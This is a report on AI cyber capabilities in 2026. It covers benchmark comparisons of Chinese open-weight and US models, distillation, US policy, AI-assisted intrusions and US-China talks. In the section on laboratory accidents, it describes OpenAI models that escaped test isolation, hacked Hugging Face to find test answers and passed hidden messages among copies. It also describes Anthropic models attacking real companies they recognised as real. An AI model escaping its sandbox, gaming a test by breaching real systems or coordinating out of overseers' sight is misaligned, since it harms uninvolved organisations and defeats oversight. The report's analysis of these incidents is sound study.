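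CAISI, the US government's testing centre, measured that skill in July. One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs inside web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy and the patch, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each stage, from triggering the flaw to running any code it likes. The other test consists of hacking puzzles. These are the scores in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026):

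| Model | Exploits | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it was released, and about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. That put it well behind Mythos Preview, contrary to the June headlines.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even with a common jailbreak, but never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks. An attacker could therefore get help writing exploits by leaving out the malicious purpose.

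### Measuring the lag

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones depend heavily on the tests used. DeepSeek's own results showed its V4 Pro model performing as well as American models that were about two months old. In April CAISI ran different tests, some of them private, and estimated that the same model was about eight months behind. Public test scores can overstate a model's ability if its developer trained it on similar questions or chose tests on which it does well. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results.

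CAISI uses a method from school examinations that gives every model an ability score and every task a difficulty score. The chance of success depends only on the difference between the two, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The scores cover mathematics, science and programming as well as hacking.

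AISI compared the models only on hacking. It matched each open-weight model with the earliest closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. In July it estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The first three rows of the table below come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the last uses the December test described below.

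| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 separate tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 separate tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | Cyber ranges | 4½ to 6 months |

GLM-5.2 did worse on the ranges than on the separate tasks. A range requires a model to carry out a plan over dozens of steps, and AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of the plan. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would make the same large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring.

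### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. American technology stocks fell, and Axios wrote that China had erased America's AI lead. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi complained that people in Washington kept drawing this conclusion from one impressive benchmark. This time it was Arena, a general ranking of models that does not measure hacking.

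*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test published a week after the release, put K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 did not reach the last stage, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws. The American models reached it on an average of 20.

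K3 got further on The Last Ones, the 32-step range that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. It averaged 17 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the range once in ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps, so on this range K3 was about five months behind. The K3 results were preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

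In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, the benchmark of known flaws that 360 later topped, although SC Media noted that it did worse than Western models on other security tests. According to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 itself and found that it came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits and that its safeguards were easy to bypass. Although Anthropic benefits commercially when customers distrust cheap Chinese models, it gains nothing from admitting that a Chinese company had nearly caught up with its restricted model in about four months.

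### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had cut hacking data from the model before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This is one of the few precautions that still works after a model is public, since nobody can bring out knowledge the model never learned. But a model, like a good programmer, can learn a lot about breaking into systems from ordinary technical material. Anyone with the weights can also add the missing knowledge with further training.

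AISI's test, published on 8 December, used new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. One of them, Doing Life, simulates a small company that has followed basic security guidance. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every machine had real-time antivirus software and that weaker ways of logging in were disabled. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi as Moonshot offered it online.

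Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version of the range, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that neither completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not need a jailbreak. The model could attack a company network despite whatever Moonshot had removed, but nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much difference the removal made without a test of the earlier model.

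Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two models. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for a model that succeeds 3 times in 10, and about 3% to 56% for one that succeeds twice, so the intervals largely overlap. With five successes in total, 3 to 2 is the closest possible split. Kimi would have needed 8 successes to Mythos 5's 2 for the difference to be statistically significant (Fisher's exact test at the 5% level).

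Kimi's one success on the harder version does not establish which model is better either. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. The test is good evidence that the two models are in the same broad class on these networks, and that Kimi can sometimes carry out the whole attack. Mythos 5 could still be considerably better than Kimi, or somewhat worse.

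AISI put the cost of a successful Kimi attack at about $42. If failed attempts cost the same and 30% succeed, an attacker would spend about $140 per success, which is still trivial for a criminal gang. AISI gave no figure for Mythos 5, but its July tests suggest that open-weight models are usually cheaper. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek made less progress.

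The length of the lag depends on whether it is measured to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro or to the publication of its weights. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and The Next Web reported the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, four and a half months later. At that point, Moonshot still controlled the model because people could use it only through the company's service. Measuring to the publication of the weights in November gives a lag of roughly five to six months. Both figures fall within AISI's earlier range of 4 to 7 months, and the institute concluded that the gap had "broadly held". The estimate assumes that the two models are equal, so if Mythos 5 is better than ten attempts could reveal, the true lag is longer.

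### OpenAI's models and Zero Energy

A week before the Kimi results, AISI had reported that two OpenAI models could do much more. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run of the Zero Energy test, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The test's designers had reviewed its security as they would a real company's and planted no route through it, so a model has to find weaknesses they did not know about.

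GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve attempts are enough to distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from a model that never succeeded, because 12 successes in 12 attempts put its true success rate at 74% or higher, with 95% confidence.

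Zero Energy still had no defenders watching for intruders, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). A member of the public would have to get past those safeguards to use GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a company, while someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro has no such obstacle.

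So Kimi had matched a June model, while the best closed models had moved well ahead. If open-weight models remain 4 to 7 months behind, counting from the date of the Zero Energy report, one will match the Astra models between April and July 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the centre responded to the Zero Energy result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

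### Distillation

American companies often attribute China's progress to distillation. To distil a better model, a developer sends it many questions or tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as the Combating Terrorism Center explains. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service, but it is less clear that it breaks any law.

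In February 2026, Anthropic made the most detailed accusation, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from technical traces such as internet addresses and, in Moonshot's case, from details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. It did not publish the underlying records. Critics replied that American developers had themselves trained their models on other people's books and websites without permission.

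Anthropic did not name Z.ai. After GLM-5.2 came out, Mallett (2026), in *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*, mentioned reports that it could be an "illegal distillation" of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but gave no evidence for them. The test scores cannot settle the question, because GLM-5.2 was weaker than both models, as would be expected of either a distilled copy or a model developed without distillation on fewer chips.

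Kimi cannot have got most of its knowledge from distilling Claude. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges Anthropic reported contained 10,000 tokens, a generous assumption for ordinary conversations, they would total 34 billion tokens. That is about 0.2% of the 15.5 trillion tokens Moonshot used to train an earlier model, Kimi K2. But a small number of good examples can matter a great deal late in training, when a developer teaches a model to use tools and carry out long tasks. Anthropic said Moonshot was seeking these skills, which a model needs on a cyber range.

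Distillation is a weaker explanation for skill at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might even explain why K3 was bad at writing them. Closed models often refuse requests to write exploits, so their answers contain few to copy. A developer can also teach this skill without another company's model, by giving its own model thousands of known flaws, running the exploits it writes, and rewarding those that work.

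AISI found that the lag between Chinese and American models hardly changed after American companies began restricting their newest models in April. If Chinese companies depended mainly on copying those models, the lag should have grown. This isn't conclusive, because Fable 5 and other strong models were available to the public for most of the period, but it suggests that ending distillation completely would slow Chinese developers without stopping them.

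### What Washington has done about Chinese models

The US government has found it easier to restrict American models than Chinese ones. Export controls regulate what leaves the country, while Chinese open-weight models enter it as files that anyone can copy. The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its Entity List in January 2025. The listing limits what American suppliers can sell the company but does not stop Americans from downloading its models.

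Congress has concentrated on the government's own use of Chinese models. The defence act passed in December 2025 told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems, and the No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in June 2025, would extend such a ban to other federal agencies. These measures are sensible protection against hidden flaws or data leaks, but they don't stop a criminal in another country from using Kimi to attack an American hospital.

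CAISI's tests have been the US government's main response to each new Chinese release. In 2026, CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May and of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. Lutnick presented the Kimi K3 result as proof that the United States was still ahead, as he had with the DeepSeek evaluation in 2025. He was right that US models ranked higher, but an attacker does not need the best model. The same test found that K3 could take over a small, weakly defended network without help, and Moonshot was about to release its weights publicly.

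The administration has also tried to give buyers an American alternative. According to ChinaTechNews, the Pentagon had made a deal by late June with Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, for classified uses. Critics wanted the administration to do more to limit American businesses' use of Chinese models. GLM-5.2 was already among the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that offers over 400, and Microsoft was considering adding Chinese models to its platforms.

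Some of those critics blamed the June controls. Niels Provos, who used to lead security teams at Google and Stripe, thought restricting American models was pushing companies around the world towards cheap Chinese ones. The timing fits his view, since GLM-5.2 came out while Fable 5 was switched off, but the Chinese model's price would have attracted customers anyway. Saif Khan, who worked on export restrictions in the Biden administration, said that banning Fable while selling China the chips to build its own version was "a gift to China".

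Moonshot has a commercial reason to publish its model's weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that other companies can then run the model on their own computers, so far more people can use it than Moonshot's own computers could serve. This is especially useful to a company in a country short of chips. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI sells access to closed models and would lose customers in such a world.

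A ban on American use of Kimi would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic more than it would protect anyone from Kimi-assisted attacks. Chip controls could do more to prevent such attacks because they make it harder for Moonshot to train its next model, but they don't affect the model it has already released.

### Whether a few months' lead is worth having

Some critics argue that restricting a model's release is pointless because attackers will soon be able to download one that is as good. For Mythos 5, this was largely true by December. An attacker who wants to break into a small company can use Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose maker cannot see what the attacker is doing or close the attacker's account. Keeping Mythos 5 from ordinary security staff now mostly handicaps defenders, at least for this kind of attack. Anthropic had already widened access to Mythos 5 in August.

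Anyone can download Kimi K3, but running it takes a lot of hardware. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips. Most criminals would have to rent computers, and the company renting them out might notice. Travis Lanham, of the security company Armadin, said of GLM-5.2 that an attacker could run it "with zero visibility to any provider or defender." That is truer of a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre than of a gang renting computers by the hour. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, removing a large model's safeguards can also damage its performance, but attackers would not need to remove Kimi's, because it refused nothing.

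The argument fails for the newest models. No open-weight model could do in December what GPT-6.2 Astra had done to Zero Energy. Releasing the Astra models without safeguards would have given every attacker that ability at once, and defenders would have lost several months to prepare. AISI calls this lag a preparation time, which is accurate as long as defenders use it to prepare.

Mythos Preview came out in April, and by November open-weight models had at least matched it on AISI's ranges. How much defenders gain from such a gap depends on how many flaws they can fix before it closes. By November, Firefox's developers had repaired hundreds of flaws, but maintainers of open-source software had patched only 12% of those that Anthropic reported to them. A model of similar skill might well find the unpatched flaws again.

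Organisations can also use the months to take basic security precautions, which do not depend on anyone finding their flaws first. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 completed only 2 of 10 attacks on Doing Life, where the simulated company had followed basic security guidance. The weaker Mythos Preview had completed 6 of 10 on The Last Ones in May. The two networks differ in other ways, so the comparison does not measure the effect of the guidance, but it suggests that ordinary precautions still make an attack harder. Kimi's 3 successes show that such precautions are not enough on their own.

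The lead also helps only those who can use the restricted model or receive patches from someone who can. A water company without access gets no head start on the flaws in its own custom software. The June export controls made this worse by taking the models away from defenders in allied countries, including AISI, while Z.ai and Moonshot kept working. If a lead lasts only five or six months, two or three weeks without the models is a noticeable part of it. Khan's advice was to use Mythos and similar models as widely as possible for defence while the United States was ahead.

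## AI in real intrusions, May to December 2026

Between May and December 2026, Google and Anthropic documented intrusions in which criminals and spies used AI to do much of the work. The attackers Anthropic caught were using its public models, not the restricted ones that had alarmed governments. The intrusions with the least human direction happened by accident, when American companies' models got onto the internet during tests and entered other organisations' systems.

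### A criminal zero-day in May

On 11 May Google reported the first zero-day exploit it believed attackers had developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), well-known criminals were planning a mass attack on a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. The exploit let someone with a valid password get past two-factor authentication. Google alerted the tool's maker and says this "may have prevented" the attack.

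Google had high confidence that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The script contained tutorial-style explanations, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a criminal could have found it by hand and then asked a model to write the script. Google also argued that language models are good at spotting this kind of flaw. The software's developer had built a mistaken exception into the login rules. A fuzzer would probably miss it because it would not make the program crash, but a careful person reading the code might also have noticed it.

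Google did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, and did not say which model they had used. It also gave only limited information about the attackers and the target (O'Brien, 2026, *‘It’s here’*), so outsiders can check little of its account.

By September, Google was describing faster attacks that needed less supervision. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed their own technical problems without an operator.

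### Students in Hunan

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was run by a Chinese-speaking espionage group, probably based in Changsha, Hunan province. Two of its operators were undergraduates at a university in the province. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

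The group had Claude search for flaws around the clock. AI agents examined security software and network equipment, suggested where flaws might be, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the group's lab. They found several zero-days in a major security product of a type that organisations use to detect intruders. Another search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a single month. The operators built these systems, used the results and took part in the break-ins themselves.

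The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took student data from an education company, entered a retailer's live systems and obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. But Anthropic also writes that the group's hands-on work "exclusively" targeted victims in China. Both statements could be true if AI agents collected the citizens' records without human involvement, but Anthropic doesn't explain this.

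Anthropic's evidence about who the operators were seems fairly specific, but its evidence linking them to the Chinese state is weaker. Thirteen agents collected public material, some of it from US military and government websites, that Anthropic thought matched state intelligence priorities. The case study does not name a government sponsor. Breaking into Chinese retailers would be strange work for an intelligence unit. The operators could have been contractors who also hacked for themselves, or students collecting exploits to sell or to show an employer.

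### Other attackers in the same report

Anthropic attributed another espionage operation to Russia, with more outside support for the attribution. The company found the operation consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group, and Microsoft had described the same method of theft in July. The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Their AI agents monitored whether security products had begun to detect the attackers' malicious software, and rebuilt the software when this happened. The human operator mainly adjusted the agents' instructions.

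A lone French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress and took over at least four websites. This is a firmer example of an AI-assisted zero-day than Google's, because the exploit worked against real victims. The activist's campaign targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, and stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

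Criminals suspected of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters did more damage, mostly starting with stolen passwords and access keys. They reached systems holding tens of millions of airline passengers' records. After one affiliate broke into a software provider, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers.

Anthropic published technical indicators for several of these groups, which partly addresses the main complaint about its report on the November 2025 espionage campaign. The company still holds most of the evidence about what the attackers asked Claude to do.

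None of the attackers used Fable or Mythos models, except in one case of distillation. A Russian-speaking criminal tried to reach an unreleased Claude model by attacking about 30 AI companies in four days, but failed. So Anthropic's restrictions seem to have kept its strongest models away from the attackers it knew about. But all of these attackers managed with weaker models, and Anthropic cannot see what people do with a downloaded Chinese model.

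### Preparations by governments

Documents leaked earlier in 2026 describe Expedition Cloud, a Chinese platform for rehearsing cyberattacks. NetAskari's *Critical strike* first reported on the documents, and The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure* examined them in more detail. The platform lets hackers practise on copies of the real networks of China's "main operational opponents" around the South China Sea and Indochina, including power and transport systems. One team maps the network and another attacks it, and the documents describe no role for defenders.

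The files were on an unsecured server that had apparently collected them from a developer's infected device. Independent experts were highly confident that the files were genuine because of their volume, complexity and variety. The developer worked on the platform for CyberPeace, a Chinese company that advertises its links to the government and military. The documents do not identify the customer, but the specialists The Record consulted thought the only plausible explanations involved the state. China's embassy in London did not answer questions about the documents.

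The evidence that the platform was meant for AI is less direct. The platform records every action in an exercise so that analysts can replay the attack and compare methods. Dakota Cary thought the ultimate purpose was to automate attacks, and Allar Vallaots, who helps run the Estonian range used in NATO exercises, explained how AI could learn from such records. Both inferred this from the design. The documents are strong evidence that someone in the Chinese state wanted to rehearse attacks on neighbouring countries, but they do not show that an AI model has carried out such an attack.

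The evidence about the United States also concerns preparation. President Trump's June memorandum shows that the administration wanted military and intelligence staff to use the most advanced models. Neither the memorandum nor Chen Yixin's September article on the danger of American models links a model to a particular operation.

Public evidence is likely to remain skewed toward foreign hackers. Anthropic and Google publish reports on foreign hackers who misuse their models to warn other companies and show that they are acting on the problem. They would have no such reason to expose an American agency that was using a model with their permission, and secrecy rules might forbid it. The number of published cases is therefore a poor guide to which government uses AI more for hacking.

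### Accidents in the laboratories' own tests

In July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an AI agent inside its systems. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and some unreleased models could exploit software flaws. It had cut the models off from the open internet and reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models used a previously unknown flaw to escape this isolation. Then, without being told to attack Hugging Face, they broke into the company to look for the answers to the test.

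OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to one internal research model. Many copies of the model, working on separate tasks, found a way to leave each other messages, share discoveries and divide the work. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the copies discussed were among these 198. Many copies already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face for days, on the mistaken assumption that the test also required proof of how they had got it. The continued attacks did not improve their test results.

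A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May. In early July the security team dealt with a related problem without understanding its significance, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests for containing real attack code. It switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy", as quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its less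 restricted models. An American company attacked by American models needed a Chinese model to investigate, which is a strong argument for approving defenders to use less restricted models before an emergency.

OpenAI's disclosure led other developers to check their own tests.

| Developer | When it became public | Whose systems the models entered | How they reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
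| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face, and accounts on other services | They exploited an unknown flaw |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations | Faulty test set-up |
| Meta | 5 August | One company | Faulty test set-up |
| Google | September | Three companies | Faulty test set-up |

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) makes the same distinction between OpenAI's accident and those at Anthropic and Meta. Meta told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much as the other companies' models had. Google's accident took place in May, and Gemini took no information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the accident to a mistake by Google's testing partner. That partner, the security firm Irregular, also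 ran the tests in which Anthropic's accidents occurred, and OpenAI disclosed a further incident at the same firm. Irregular's set-ups therefore contributed to accidents at three of the largest developers.

Anthropic found its first three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of its data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. The models mostly used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords. The two victims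 Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

At first Anthropic blamed the test set-up more than the models, but it changed its mind on 9 September, when it disclosed a fourth incident, from January. It thought the models had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing good evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their task recklessly. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still attacked until the evidence was unmistakable.

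In July, Anthropic cited as an encouraging sign that an unreleased research model had stopped attacking once it realised its target was real. But when the company reran that incident from various points, the model usually kept attacking. In a simulated version of the accidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models may do better partly because they can tell they are in a simulation.

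Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate accident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately put the model online for the test.

Attribution is most certain in these cases because the companies had complete records and little reason to invent something so embarrassing. The accidents also showed that models could break into real organisations, not just the simulated ones in the institute's cyber ranges. Hugging Face's defenders did, however, detect and stop the agents. A criminal using the same models through OpenAI's or Anthropic's service would also face the safeguards that the companies had removed for testing.

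### The PHP flaws in October

In October, details leaked of two critical flaws in PHP that researchers had found with AI and reported privately. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The claim is plausible, because the earliest known attempt to exploit the flaws came two months after the researchers found them in August.

Amazon recorded that attempt on 17 October, four days before the patches, but could not tell whether it would have worked on a real system (EconoTimes, *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts*, 2026). Several other companies also saw attempts before the patches came out (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, 2026), so some attackers knew of the flaws while they were still zero-days.

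AI had shortened the search for the flaws, but not the work of installing the patches. Once the patches were out, many administrators spent the day working out first whether they were running PHP at all, then where to get the update and how to confirm that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

The security firm watchTowr saw attacks on the day of the release but did not identify the attackers or say how many organisations they had broken into (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, but one person with a script can make a great many. By 27 October CISA and outside researchers had confirmed that some attempts had succeeded (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). Jones also wrote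 that the security industry was facing scrutiny because the danger it had warned of earlier had been slow to appear.

The attackers may have used AI models to turn the leaked details into exploits, but skilled people could have done this by hand.

### Have attacks increased?

On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. They expected frontier models to transform attack and defence, and wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The agencies urged organisations to install patches faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access and rehearse their response to a break-in. CyberScoop took the warning to mean that within the year the public would have hacking abilities like those of the restricted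 models.

That part of the warning came true in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The agencies did not predict how many attacks there would be, so their broader claim about the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks is harder to test.

Epoch AI's comparison and Anthropic's disclosure figures showed that discoveries of flaws have clearly risen. By VulnCheck's count, known attacks on the newly found flaws have been rare, but the count covers only flaws that Anthropic found, so it cannot show whether attacks in general rose or fell.

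Part of the explanation is that Glasswing members and AI companies paid for very large searches and reported the results privately. If defenders report three times as many flaws while attackers exploit the same number as before, the share under attack falls by two-thirds, even though attackers do just as much harm. Many of the new flaws may also be useless to attackers, since maintainers often rated them less serious than Claude did.

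Attackers also have easier ways in than exploiting software flaws. Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with stolen credentials, and Anthropic's models got into real organisations through weak passwords. AI can make such attacks faster and larger without raising the count of exploited flaws, and it may not raise the count of incidents much either. The theft of data belonging to about 200 organisations through a single software provider could appear in the statistics as one break-in.

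Some attacks are missing from the counts because nobody has noticed them. Spies try to stay hidden for months, and two of Anthropic's accidental victims learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them. Even when a victim finds an exploit, it may not be obvious that AI wrote it. Google recognised the May exploit as AI-written by its tutorial-style comments, which a more careful criminal would have deleted.

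The work people have to do after a break-in also limits how many attacks there can be. A gang that steals data from ten times as many companies still has to decide what is valuable, negotiate with the victims and launder any money they pay. AI can help with some of this, but more break-ins do not automatically bring in more money.

A low number of known attacks up to early December 2026 is weak evidence about what criminals will do with a model as strong as Kimi K3.1 Pro. For most of the year, developers restricted the strongest models or released them with safeguards, and open-weight models were weaker. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for only a few weeks by early December. Attackers needed time to set it up and choose targets, and victims needed time to discover the break-ins.

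## Talks between Washington and Beijing, May to November 2026

The United States and China reached only one important agreement about hacking before 2026. Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made it in September 2015, and it seemed to work for a while before it failed. The two governments held their only official meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024.

### The 2015 promise and the Geneva meeting

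In 2015 each government promised not to hack foreign companies for trade secrets and other business information in order to give its own companies an advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help investigating malicious hacking and to set up a hotline for disputes about those requests.

The 2015 promise did not cover ordinary espionage. It would not have forbidden the theft of records on more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office. US officials had discovered that hack earlier in the year and privately blamed China.

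The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye also credited China's reorganisation of its military and the publicity about earlier attacks. Some groups may have become harder to detect. By November 2018 a senior NSA official was accusing China of breaking the promise, and the next month US prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing business secrets in association with the MSS. Beijing denied the allegations.

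In Geneva, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on technology. The officials issued no joint statement. In Lima that November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### From Beijing to the White House

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. China announced that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI, but Washington at first issued no matching statement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet from 17 May, refers to "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an autumn visit by Xi. A centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework and that the long-term prospects for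 cooperation were promising.

Trump also said that both countries carry out cyberattacks, which was more candid than most official statements on the subject. His remark made a general promise to stop hacking look unlikely, since neither government seemed ready to give up cyberattacks.

The next serious talks took place in New York on 20 September, a week after China's minister of state security had named two American models as a threat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky (2026, *Bessent*). Bessent wanted the world's two leading AI powers to be more open with each other.

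The Chinese account was much vaguer. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), said that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI but gave no specifics. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal, and that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the talks.

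Xi then visited Washington. On 25 September three authors at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced one, and the Chinese government confirmed it the next day in nearly the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which promise a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

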